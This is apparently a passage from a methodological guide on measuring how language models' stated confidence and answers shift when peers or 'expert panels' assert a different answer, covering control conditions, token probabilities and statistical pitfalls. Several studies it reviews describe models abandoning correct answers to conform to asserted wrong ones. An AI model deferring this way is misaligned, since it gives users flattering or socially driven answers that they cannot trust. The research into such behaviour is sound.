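A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is rating. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

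Tracking a model's confidence in its initial option can mislead researchers. If the model first answers B and then switches to D, its confidence in B may fall partly because B is no longer its current answer, on top of any effect of the peers' evidence. Asking for a percentage for every option in both rounds avoids singling out one answer as the model's own, though the earlier answer is still visible in the conversation.

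### Correctness or willingness to commit

Stated confidence may also measure something other than correctness. To test this, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence without being told what came next. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence reading, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separated the answers the model later chose to show from those it withheld.

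Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model committed to an answer than of whether the answer was correct. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The gap was about as large in the four reasoning models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, as in the four models without reasoning. Temperature-scaled token probabilities predicted commitment and correctness about equally well. In the models without reasoning, they also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

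The gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer that it rates below some threshold. Its ratings would then predict its decisions very well, even if they were genuine but noisy estimates of correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, what remained of the labelled ratings still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49).

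Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit, but persistent mistakes in self-assessment could also explain the result. A model that wrongly judges an answer to be good will rate it highly and then commit to it, so part of its stated confidence would predict commitment but not correctness. Under either explanation, part of stated confidence tracks what the model will do with an answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

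A model that states lower confidence after peers disagree may have become less willing to stand by its answer without judging it less likely to be right. This is close to what Deutsch and Gerard meant by normative influence. If token probabilities are available and the model doesn't reason at length, it can help to measure them alongside stated confidence. A fall in stated confidence with little change in token probabilities suggests the model may be less willing to commit, though the wording of the second prompt could also cause it.

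### Where stated confidence comes from

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, the model may have no useful assessment of its answers, or it may have one and report it badly. Interpretability researchers look for such an assessment in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer of the network.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated whether Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence while answering or only when asked for a rating. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and the request for a rating, in that order. At each position the model can use only earlier text, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

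To test whether those activations affect the rating, the researchers calculated the average difference between activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers, and added or subtracted it at the line break. The rating rose or fell accordingly, but the same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged, and it fell more than when they copied activations from another high-confidence question.

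Another test prevented the model from drawing on parts of the text when it wrote its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. This suggests that the model retrieves an assessment it has already made instead of producing one on request. The blocking result is the weakest part of the evidence, since most ratings stayed the same and the effect disappeared with a longer prompt. It may have disappeared because the information also travelled through the instructions in between. The other interventions support the same conclusion, and similar experiments on two other models also located confidence at the line break.

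The content of the stored assessment is less clear. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations hold a richer evaluation of the answer. But activations that predict the confidence rating may not predict correctness as well. In the later abstention study, Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.94 at predicting whether the model would commit to its answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct.

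There is better evidence that stated confidence omits some of the model's information about correctness. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and the best classifier trained on its activations reached 0.837. The classifier learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it may pick up information that the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence could be decoded even at positions where altering the activations did not change the rating.

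Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The preregistered version left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so almost every training example had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. An exploratory version that included those questions reached 0.774. Training on the same confidence values in shuffled order gave 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The training may also have taught the model a new way to judge questions, so the gain doesn't show that the model already had a good assessment that it failed to report.

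Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, and compared the activations. They focused on cases where the model had been confident in its wrong answer and became much less confident after the replacement. In these cases, removing the 3,000 most influential connections, out of more than 500,000, reduced the models' preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%.

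Suppressing ten components in the Llama model cut its ECE on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018. This is good evidence that a small part of the network inflates the ratings, but not that the model also has an accurate assessment of its answers. The Brier score after the intervention was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and rated its confidence in every answer at 20% would score almost the same, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, although its ratings would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A milder intervention had a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so the setting with the lowest calibration error did not give the most informative ratings.

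The experiments make it likely that some models assess their answers as they produce them, and that this assessment influences their confidence ratings. They also show that small models' activations contain information about correctness that the ratings leave out. It is still uncertain whether this information is an accurate self-assessment that the models report badly, because the stored state that drives the ratings seems to follow a model's commitment to its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

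### When stated confidence is still useful

Despite these problems, stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and for reasoning models it may be the best measure available from a single run. Kumaran could compare it with token probabilities in seven combinations of reasoning model and question set, and stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better in four. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models that reasoned step by step. Terranova and colleagues found the reverse on multiple-choice questions. Step-by-step reasoning may explain the difference, since it pushes the probability of the answer letter towards 1.

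A confidence reading's link to behaviour can be useful to a developer who wants to know whether an agent will keep its answer when others disagree, because that is at least partly a question of commitment. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence and calibrated token probabilities each helped to predict when four models would abstain, even after accounting for the other.

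How good a confidence reading has to be depends on the comparison being made. To test whether named experts move a model more than anonymous peers do, a researcher needs to ask the same confidence question in both conditions and get readings that vary. A bias that affects both conditions equally may cancel out. A comparison with Bayes' rule also needs a calibrated starting probability. If the model is overconfident, the researcher can fit a correction on separate questions of similar difficulty, as long as the readings aren't saturated.

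These studies mostly tested models from 2024 to early 2026. None covers the newer models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's conformity experiment, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so researchers who want to use those models' stated confidence will have to check how reliable it is themselves. The first round of a peer experiment already provides the answers and confidence readings needed to look for saturation and calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Only the rewording and abstention tests require extra model calls, and running them on a sample of the questions is enough to reveal a large problem.

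## Setting up the exposure and its control conditions

Once the confidence readings pass these checks, the researcher can write the exposure that comes between them. In the B and D example, the exposure combines a request to answer again, extra text, six assertions that D is right, and six people who make them. Any of these could change the answer or the confidence reading. Control conditions leave out one part at a time, so the difference between two conditions shows the effect of the missing part.

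### Building the exposure

Researchers can write the peers' messages themselves or collect them from real agents. Qu and colleagues fill in templates such as "I am leaning toward (D)" and sign them with common first names. Templates keep everything constant except the factor under study, but they leave out the arguments and replies of a live discussion. Real agents produce more realistic messages, but the researcher can't choose what they contain. Hao and colleagues used five GPT-4o agents. In 49% of the cases where an agent started with a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone, none of the other four had the right answer. Following a peer could not have corrected those agents, so a low beneficial revision rate would partly reflect a lack of correct answers among the peers.

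The researcher also decides how much the peers agree. All six may give the same wrong answer, or their answers may be mixed, but studies define "mixed" differently. In Qu and colleagues' mixed condition, three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, so the right answer has the most support. Hu and Qu instead use three assertions of the right answer and three of the same wrong answer. Harmful revision was 15.6% in the first design and 36.5% in the second when the speakers were numbered people, though the studies also tested different sets of models.

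More peers don't always have more influence. Hao and colleagues varied the group from 3 to 11 agents and found no steady trend in how often agents adopted a peer's answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten small open-weight models and found that conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others.

A label can describe a source's status or its track record. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) described a peer to three open-weight models as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They measured how far each description shifted the log ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of the model's earlier answer. Changing the record from poor to strong shifted the log ratio by 0.56, 0.88 and 1.91 in the three models, while changing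 the member of the public to a professor shifted it by only 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. A study of authority labels should therefore leave out any hint of past accuracy, because that would give the model a reason to trust the label.

Peers can also give reasons for their answers. On the same scale, Batra and colleagues found that bare answers shifted Qwen3.5-9B by 0.59, while the peers' reasoning with the final answer line removed shifted it by 1.31. Even poor reasoning can affect a model's answer. Hao and colleagues showed models one peer's wrong answer on cases chosen for their susceptibility. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the question, and 87% when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument. The generic text made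 DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, while the plausible argument made it more likely.

A model may be right to give some weight to an argument, and it is hard to calculate how much, so deference is easier to study when the model sees only bare answers. Full messages are better for predicting how a deployed system will behave.

### From a plain re-ask to an expert panel

Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. They used token probabilities in both rounds and counted the most probable option as the answer, which avoids random variation from sampling. In the main conditions, they showed the model six lines asserting the wrong option to which it had initially given the highest probability.

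| Text inserted before the final answer | Harmful revision rate | Average change in the probability of the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | −0.015 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | −0.025 |
| "The answer is D", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% | +0.212 |
| The same line from six numbered people | 57.4% | +0.199 |
| Conversational messages from six named people | 66.8% | +0.287 |
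| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | +0.374 |

The plain re-ask measures how often an answer changes when the model receives no new information. Its wording matters, because a request to double-check can imply that the answer is wrong. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues told it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. The re-ask should therefore use the same final request as the exposure.

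A control with neutral text of equal length tests whether extra text alone changes the model's answer or confidence. Hu and Qu's reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully", gave no answer but nearly doubled harmful revision. However, they also repeatedly urged the model to reconsider, so the increase may not be due to length. Qu and colleagues offer an alternative in which all six peers say they are unsure. Bertalanič and Fortuna used peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, though they note that it could still give the model useful arithmetic or formatting.

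The no-source condition asserts the same answer without naming a speaker, and it accounts for the largest jump in the table. To test whether the asserted answer caused this jump, Hu and Qu replaced it in all six lines with an option that didn't exist, such as E when the choices ran from A to D, and harmful revision fell to 15.2%. Paraphrasing the lines so that no two were identical left the rate at 65.9%.

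Two other results suggest that persuasion is only part of the effect. When the unattributed lines asserted the right answer, models still abandoned 25.7% of their initially right answers, more than with neutral reminders. The inserted text seems to disrupt some answers even when it supports them. In a test on two models without answer options, the no-source rate was 75.4%, but asking again without an assertion produced a rate of about 49%. The assertion added about 26 points, compared with 56 in the main experiment.

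Naming ordinary people as the source did not reliably increase harmful revision. Compared with the no-source condition, citing numbered people lowered harmful revision in four of the six models and raised it in the other two.

In a test on two models, Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines. A single unattributed line produced a harmful revision rate of 91.6%, and repeating it six times produced 74.7%. With one named speaker the rate was 51.3%, and with six it was 62.7%. The fall from 91.6% to 74.7% is evidence against Hu and Qu's suggestion that models may treat repeated assertions as accumulating evidence. Because the number of lines can change the revision rate, it must be the same in every condition.

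The expert panel produced more harmful revision than the no-source condition in every model, by 1.6 to 29.7 points. Most of this increase seems to come from the sentence introducing the panel. On questions where the model's initial confidence was below 90%, adding only the word "Expert" to each line raised harmful revision by 1.9 points, and adding the introduction raised it by another 8.8 points.

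### How much the expert panel adds

The expert panel's share of the effect depends on the measure. Compared with the no-source condition, the panel raised harmful revision from 66.5% to 79.4%, an increase of 12.9 points, or 16% of the total. It raised the shift in probability from 0.212 to 0.374, an increase of 0.162, or 43% of the total. Subtracting the plain re-ask first gives similar shares, 19% and 42%.

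One reason for the difference is that an answer can switch only once. If the unattributed lines are enough to move a model from B to D, the expert panel can't add another revision, but it can still make D more probable.

The two measures also seem to cover different questions. The harmful revision rate includes only answers that were right at first. When those answers switched, the probability of the wrong option rose by 0.79 on average. Since two-thirds of them switched, the average shift across all of them should be about 0.5, well above the reported 0.212. The reported average therefore probably includes questions the model initially got wrong, where the panel asserted the model's own first answer. Some of the 43% may thus reflect experts agreeing with a wrong answer the model had already given. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both measures.

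### Whether an unattributed assertion is a fair baseline

In Hu and Qu's "speaker-free" condition, the prompt names no source, but a model may still treat the stated answer as evidence. It could take an unexplained "The answer is D" for an answer key or for the user's own opinion. Subtracting the no-source rate would then remove some of the deference the study is meant to measure.

Their tests give this objection some support. The random-string preface described earlier sharply reduced harmful revision. In the same test on two models, attributing the lines to a person reduced it from 97.0% to 91.5%, and attributing them to a database reduced it to 85.3%. Leaving out the source therefore has a different effect from presenting an untrustworthy one. But when Hu and Qu presented the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log, the six models together still abandoned 67.7% of their right answers,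 about as many as with no source. A model that weighed the text by its reliability should have discounted the log.

The wording of the no-source condition may also matter. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, place or object. They first measured answer probabilities with no source information, then attributed one claim to a source and marked the other "No source available". All 13 models shifted towards the attributed claim. This seems to conflict with Hu and Qu's finding that naming people often reduces a claim's influence, but "No source available" draws attention to the missing source, while Hu and Qu don't mention one. The models also had no prior knowledge of the fictional facts and had to choose between two claims.

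The no-source condition is therefore best treated as a reference point. Subtracting it shows the effect of naming experts instead of nobody, but it doesn't divide the response into social and non-social parts or show that speakers are unimportant. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on a model's own earlier response and a peer's response without changing the text. The models shifted by 0.75 to 1.30 on the log scale towards whichever response was labelled as their own, while moving a response to another position shifted them by 0.03 or less.

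### Matching each answer with its own control

Hao and colleagues compared conditions case by case. Starting from the same first answer, each GPT-4o agent answered again in three separate calls. It reconsidered alone, saw the other four agents' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. The answer changed in 37.0%, 46.9% and 50.6% of cases respectively. Comparing the three outcomes for each case gives five categories:

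| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Stable in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it adopted a peer's answer after seeing its peers' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, but the term describes only the pattern of answers. In 349 of the 960 cases, the agent changed from a wrong answer to the right one.

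Subtracting the rate of answer changes when the agent was alone (37.0%) from the rate after it saw its peers' answers (46.9%) gives a smaller effect, 9.9 points, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. In 1,094 cases the agent kept its answer when alone but changed it after seeing its peers' answers, and in another 581 it did the reverse. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when alone and only 48% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtraction would give a negative effect, even though it adopted a peer's answer in about 39% of the cases that were stable when it was alone.

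The matched method has a weakness, because keeping an answer once doesn't prove it is stable. When Hao and colleagues made three identical first-round calls to GPT-4o at temperature 0 on a set of difficult science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Some of the 960 agents might therefore have changed their answers on a second attempt without seeing any peers' answers, and some of those changes would have matched a peer's answer by chance. A researcher can estimate how often this happens by running the solo condition twice, and should then compare the 29.3% with the share of cases that were stable in the first run but moved to a peer's answer in the second.

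Batra and colleagues asked each model for an answer before it had written any new reasoning, then checked whether this matched the answer it eventually changed to. The two matched in 49% to 65% of cases when the model had read its peers' messages, compared with 13% to 35% when it reconsidered alone. Many of the changes after peer messages therefore seem to happen while the model reads the messages, before it writes any argument for the new answer.

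### Recording confidence in every condition

A control condition can change a model's confidence even when it changes none of the model's answers. In one of Kumaran and colleagues' control conditions, the second prompt mentioned an adviser but hid the adviser's answer. The model, Gemma 3 12B, could see its own first answer and never changed it, but its confidence in that answer rose by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When its first answer was hidden too, its average confidence barely changed.

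Without a confidence reading from this control, a researcher could misjudge the effect of advice. Suppose a model's confidence in B rises from 60% to 70% after an adviser chooses D. If it would have risen to 81% without the advice, the advice lowered it by 11 points, but a researcher who saw only the rise could conclude that the advice had raised it. Kumaran and colleagues subtract the average rise in the control before calculating how strongly the model responded to opposing advice.

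Stated confidence can also change without new evidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated identical copies of themselves after being told that their chance of winning was 50%. Their average stated confidence of winning still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Harshavardhan asked models neutral follow-up questions over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 points when it answered the original question repeatedly in fresh conversations. The confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than a point. The study used only 15 questions per model, so it is weak evidence that drift differs between models, but it is a reason to measure drift in the model under study.

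### A minimal set of conditions

A study of whether models defer to experts needs at least the following second-round conditions:

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The first round | Instability and the effect of asking again |
| Ask again, in a second run | The first run | Chance variation between identical calls |
| Neutral text of equal length | Ask again | The effect of extra text |
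| Asserted answer with no source | Neutral text | The effect of the asserted answer |
| Same answer from ordinary people | No source | The effect of naming speakers |
| Same answer from experts | Ordinary people | The effect of the authority label |

The second run is unnecessary if identical calls always give the same reading. Every condition should start from the same first-round answer and end with the same request, and the confidence reading should cover every option. The last three conditions should also present the same option as the answer, in the same number of lines. If an introduction describes the experts as a panel, it should describe the ordinary people as a panel too, so that only the label differs.

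For 500 questions, this takes 500 first-round calls and 3,000 second-round calls. At the earlier estimate of 2.2 cents per call for Claude Fable 5.2, the total is about $77, or slightly more because the second-round prompts are longer. On a smaller budget, the plain re-ask, no-source assertion and expert conditions are enough to calculate the main quantities that Hu and Qu recommend reporting.

A study of social pressure needs a further comparison, such as the one Bito and colleagues made between named and anonymous ballots. They also varied whether the peers had already seen the room where the fruit would go. Having seen the room makes the peers' opinions stronger evidence.

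## Calculating the change in confidence

A researcher can calculate the change by subtracting the confidence reading before the exposure from the one after it, but the result depends on which answer each reading refers to. For the same two replies, one reasonable calculation can give a fall of 10 points and another a fall of 65.

### Which probabilities to compare

The common measure, which Qu and colleagues use, is final stated confidence minus initial stated confidence. This works when the model keeps its answer, but when the model switches, the measure subtracts confidence in one answer from confidence in another.

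Suppose a model answers A with 80% confidence, reads that its peers chose B, and then answers B with 70% confidence. A can now have at most 30%, so the model's confidence in A has fallen by at least 50 points. In log-odds, A has gone from 1.39 to −0.85 or lower, a fall of at least 2.2. Subtracting the first confidence from the second gives only −10 points, which understates the change because the two figures are for different answers.

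To find the exact fall, the researcher needs a reading for every option. Suppose these are the full readings:

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 70% |
| C | 6% | 10% |
| D | 4% | 5% |

"Confidence change" can then refer to four different quantities. In the formulas, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities before and after the exposure, a₀ and a₁ are the model's initial and final answers, and w is the option the peers asserted.

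| Quantity | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in stated confidence | p₁(a₁) − p₀(a₀) | −10 points |
| Change in the initial option | p₁(a₀) − p₀(a₀) | −65 points |
| Change in the asserted option | p₁(w) − p₀(w) | +60 points |
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|p₁(o) − p₀(o)\| over all options o | 65 points |

Kumaran and colleagues measure the change in confidence in the initial option, which shows how far the model moved away from its own answer. Hu and Qu measure the change in confidence in the asserted option, which shows how far the model moved towards the answer it read. The two measures can differ because a model can lose confidence in its own answer without accepting the asserted one. In Qu and colleagues' study, when peers gave mixed answers, 16.3% of the harmful revisions ended on a wrong option that no peer had chosen.

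Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, generalise the change in the asserted option's probability. Their targeted persuasion score is the distance between the model's probabilities and a chosen target before it reads a text, minus the distance afterwards. If the target is certainty in B, the distance is 1 − p(B), so the score equals the rise in the probability of B. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement. In some cases the statement substantially raised the probability of the false answer without making it the top answer, so a count of revisions would have missed the effect.

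The score can also account for how close answers are to each other. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, and a reviewer gives it a 9. If the model goes from 100% confidence in a 3 to 100% confidence in a 7, its probability for 9 is still zero, but it has moved 4 points on a scale that spans 9, so the score is 0.44. This version suits numerical estimates, where matching the peers' exact number matters less than moving towards it.

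A distance between the two full distributions includes changes across all the options, but it doesn't show whether the model moved toward the group's answer or away from it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. On one question, GPT-6 Sol never chose "decayed" when it answered alone, but chose it in 41% of runs after five simulated participants did, a divergence of 0.24. On another question, one of the models moved away from the group. It chose "deserted" in 43% of runs alone but in only 2% after five participants chose it, and the divergence was almost the same, at 0.22.

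The average distance is also above zero when nothing has changed. If a model splits evenly between two words in both rounds, and each round has 100 runs, chance alone produces an average distance of about 5.6 points. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou therefore shuffle the labels that show which round each answer came from, repeat this 20,000 times, and check how often the shuffled rounds differ as much as the real ones. In their data the distances added little information, since the models chose something outside the two main words in only 583 of 197,976 runs.

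For a study of deference, the change in the model's confidence in its initial answer is usually the best main measure, because it means the same thing whether or not the model switches answers. If the study recorded confidence only in the chosen answer, the researcher can report the simple difference when the model kept its answer and the minimum fall when it switched.

### Percentage points or log-odds

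A rise in confidence from 50% to 54% and a rise from 95% to 99% are both 4 percentage points. In log-odds, the first is 0.16 and the second is 1.65, about ten times as large. The second is larger because the chance of error falls from 5% to 1%, compared with a fall from 50% to 46% in the first.

Percentage points are better for measuring practical consequences, such as how many more answers will be right or whether the model's confidence crosses the threshold for human review. Log-odds better measure how strongly a model responds to evidence, because a given piece of evidence should produce the same log-odds change from any starting point. Atwell and colleagues use log-odds to avoid the outliers that proportional changes produce when the starting probability is very small, such as the fivefold increase when confidence rises from 1% to 5%.

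The choice of scale can determine whether confidence appears to rise or fall on average. Suppose confidence rises from 95% to 99% on one question and falls from 60% to 50% on another. The average change is −3 points, but the average log-odds change is +0.62. Researchers who find such a conflict should report both figures, because the conflict means the result depends on a few readings near 100%.

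Large changes in log-odds can also make a shift in confidence look bigger than it is. Kumaran and colleagues point out that going from 75% to 98% adds 2.8 to the log-odds. They left 12% of the data out of one log-odds plot because the values were too extreme for the axes.

Rounding causes the largest errors in log-odds near 0% and 100%. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, a stated 50% could be anything from 47.5% to 52.5%, a range of 0.2 in log-odds. A stated 95% could be anything from 92.5% to 97.5%, a range of 1.15. Part of an apparent change near 100% may therefore come from rounding.

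Readings of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds. Restricting readings to the range from 0 to 1, as Atwell and colleagues do, keeps them valid as probabilities but doesn't remove the infinities. Researchers usually use a narrower range, such as 1% to 99%, but the choice of limits then affects the result. If confidence falls from 100% to 80%, the change in log-odds is −3.2 with an upper limit of 99% and −5.5 with one of 99.9%. Researchers should choose the limits before seeing the results and check whether other limits would change the conclusion.

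Sampled confidence has the same problem, because many answers never appear in 100 runs. A common correction adds half a run to the count for the answer and half a run to the combined count for all other answers. Even then, going from 0 to 1 run in 100 changes the log-odds by 1.1, while going from 50 to 51 changes them by 0.04. Percentage points are safer for such data. Ratings from 1 to 10 aren't probabilities, so a study of ratings can't use percentage points, but it can report the average change in steps and the shares of ratings that rose and fell.

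### When a reporting bias cancels

Subtracting two readings removes a bias only if the bias is the same in both. If b₀ and b₁ are the amounts by which the model overstates its confidence before and after the exposure, then:

measured change = (p₁ − p₀) + (b₁ − b₀)

Suppose accurate confidence readings would fall from 70% to 60% after a model sees the others' answers. If the model overstates its confidence by 15 points both times, it reports 85% and then 75%, so the measured change is still −10 points. If the overstatement grows to 20 points in the second reading, the model reports 85% and then 80%, and the measured change is only −5 points. Even a constant bias of 15 points doesn't cancel in log-odds, where the accurate change is −0.44 and the measured change is −0.64.

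An intervention can change how people use a rating scale. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of an intervention meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the intervention had helped. Howard and colleagues proposed that the intervention had changed participants' internal standard for dogmatism. If so, the ratings from before and after the intervention differ partly because the standard changed, and comparing them is invalid, as *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* explains.

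Howard and colleagues addressed this by asking people, after the intervention, to rate how they had been before it, so that the before and after ratings used the same standard. This is less promising for a language model. If asked how likely A had seemed before it read the peers' messages, the model can either repeat a number still in the conversation or make a new estimate, which the messages may influence.

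A control condition without peers removes some biases, such as the boost in confidence from seeing an earlier answer, but it can't remove a bias that the peers' messages cause. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence fell by 2.93 steps on the ten-point scale when all six peers said they were unsure, compared with 0.33 when all six named an answer. The models may have treated the peers' doubt as evidence that the question was hard, or they may have copied the peers' tone when rating their own confidence.

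### Averaging only the changed answers

Researchers often report the average confidence change among answers that switched. These cases are not typical because they include the questions where exposure had the most effect. This partly explains why Hu and Qu's average shift was much larger among harmful revisions than overall.

Comparing such averages between conditions is even riskier, because the model may switch on different questions in each. Suppose a weak exposure makes a model switch on ten questions where it was unsure, and its rating on each rises from 5 to 7. A stronger exposure has the same effect on those ten questions and also makes the model switch on ten others, where its rating falls from 9 to 7. The average change among switched answers is +2 for the weak exposure and 0 for the strong one. This difference comes entirely from the ten added questions, but it could be mistaken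 for evidence that stronger pressure leaves the model less sure of its new answers.

This affects Qu and colleagues' comparison of confidence changes, which covers only revised answers. The model switched 15.6% of its initially right answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9% when they were all wrong, so the two average changes come from very different sets of questions. A fairer comparison would use every question, or at least the questions on which the model switched in both conditions.

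### Ceilings and regression to the mean

A rating of 10 can't rise because it is already at the top of the scale. Suppose agreement from peers would raise a model's confidence by one step and disagreement would lower it by one step. If half of the initial ratings are already 10, the average change will be +0.5 after agreement and −1 after disagreement. Disagreement will seem to have twice the influence of agreement, but only because the scale has no room for half of the increases.

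Kumaran and colleagues met this problem even with token probabilities. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, supportive advice had an estimated effect of 0.17 on its confidence. When it could see the answer, the estimate was 0.01, but most of the readings in that condition were above 0.9. They therefore couldn't tell whether a model gives extra weight to advice that supports an answer it can see. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing agreement and disagreement only on questions with a middling initial confidence, as long as they also allow for the effect of selecting questions by their first reading.

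This effect is regression to the mean. Suppose a model's confidence averages 70% on every question, but each reading is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. If a researcher selects the questions with a first reading of 80%, their second readings will average 70%, a fall of 10 points even if the model sees no peer answers. Questions with a first reading of 60% will rise by an average of 10 points. Across all the questions, the correlation between initial confidence and the change will be −0.71, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that peers have more effect on confident answers.

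Token probabilities vary less between identical calls, but selection can still bias the measured change when a rewording affects some questions more than others. Tracking the initial option can also make confidence appear to fall, because the model picked that option when its reading was high. Tracking the final answer tends to make confidence appear to rise, because the model picked it when its second reading was high. The simplest protection is to apply the same selection to a control that repeats the question without an exposure, then subtract the control's change from the change measured after exposure. Alternatively, the researcher can select questions using one set of first-round readings and measure the change from another set.

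### Opposite changes and repeated questions

The average change in confidence can be near zero even when confidence changes greatly on individual questions. If confidence in the initial option falls by 30 points on 50 questions and rises by 30 points on another 50, the average change is zero. Hu and Qu found that, with three unattributed lines asserting the right answer and three asserting a wrong one, the average probability of the wrong option changed by only −0.04, although 44.3% of initially right answers became wrong. They attribute the small average change to increases on some questions offsetting decreases on others.

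Averages over models can hide differences in the same way, so researchers should give results for each model and report how many readings rose and fell. But splitting the data needs care. Atwell and colleagues measured how far each model's probabilities were from those implied by Bayes' rule, before and after adding the user's opinion. GPT-4o mini's error barely changed overall (−0.012), but it rose by 0.097 where the model had already updated too far and fell by 0.104 where it hadn't updated far enough. These groups included only cases in which the user's opinion raised the probability further, so the error in the first group was bound to rise, and its direction is not a separate finding.

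Using the same questions in every condition makes comparisons more precise, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. But repeated answers to one question aren't independent evidence. Suppose a researcher runs 50 questions 20 times each, and the change in confidence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points for the average change. If the 20 runs of each question give much the same change, the correct standard error is about 2.8 points, and an average change of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

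Qu and colleagues deal with this by fitting a regression that gives each question its own baseline. They also note that with around 100,000 rows almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value. Hu and Qu check their main result by averaging within each of the 42 combinations of model and question set and treating each combination as one observation. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou calculate their intervals by resampling combinations of model and sentence. This accounts for repeated runs, but all six models answered questions built from the same ten sentences, so the intervals may be too narrow for new sentences.

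### Combining the answer and the confidence

Researchers sometimes read a cause into the combination of the final answer and the stated confidence. For example, they may take a changed answer with lower confidence as a sign of reluctant conformity. Each combination has several possible explanations:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Up | Peers' agreement counted as evidence; a boost from seeing the earlier answer; a low first reading that returned to normal |
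| Kept | Down | Some weight given to disagreement; less willingness to commit; a high first reading that returned to normal |
| Changed | Up | Strong evidence for the new answer; copying of repeated text; a first answer that was close to a guess |
| Changed | Down | Evidence that only just favours the new answer; deference without conviction; random switching between two close options |

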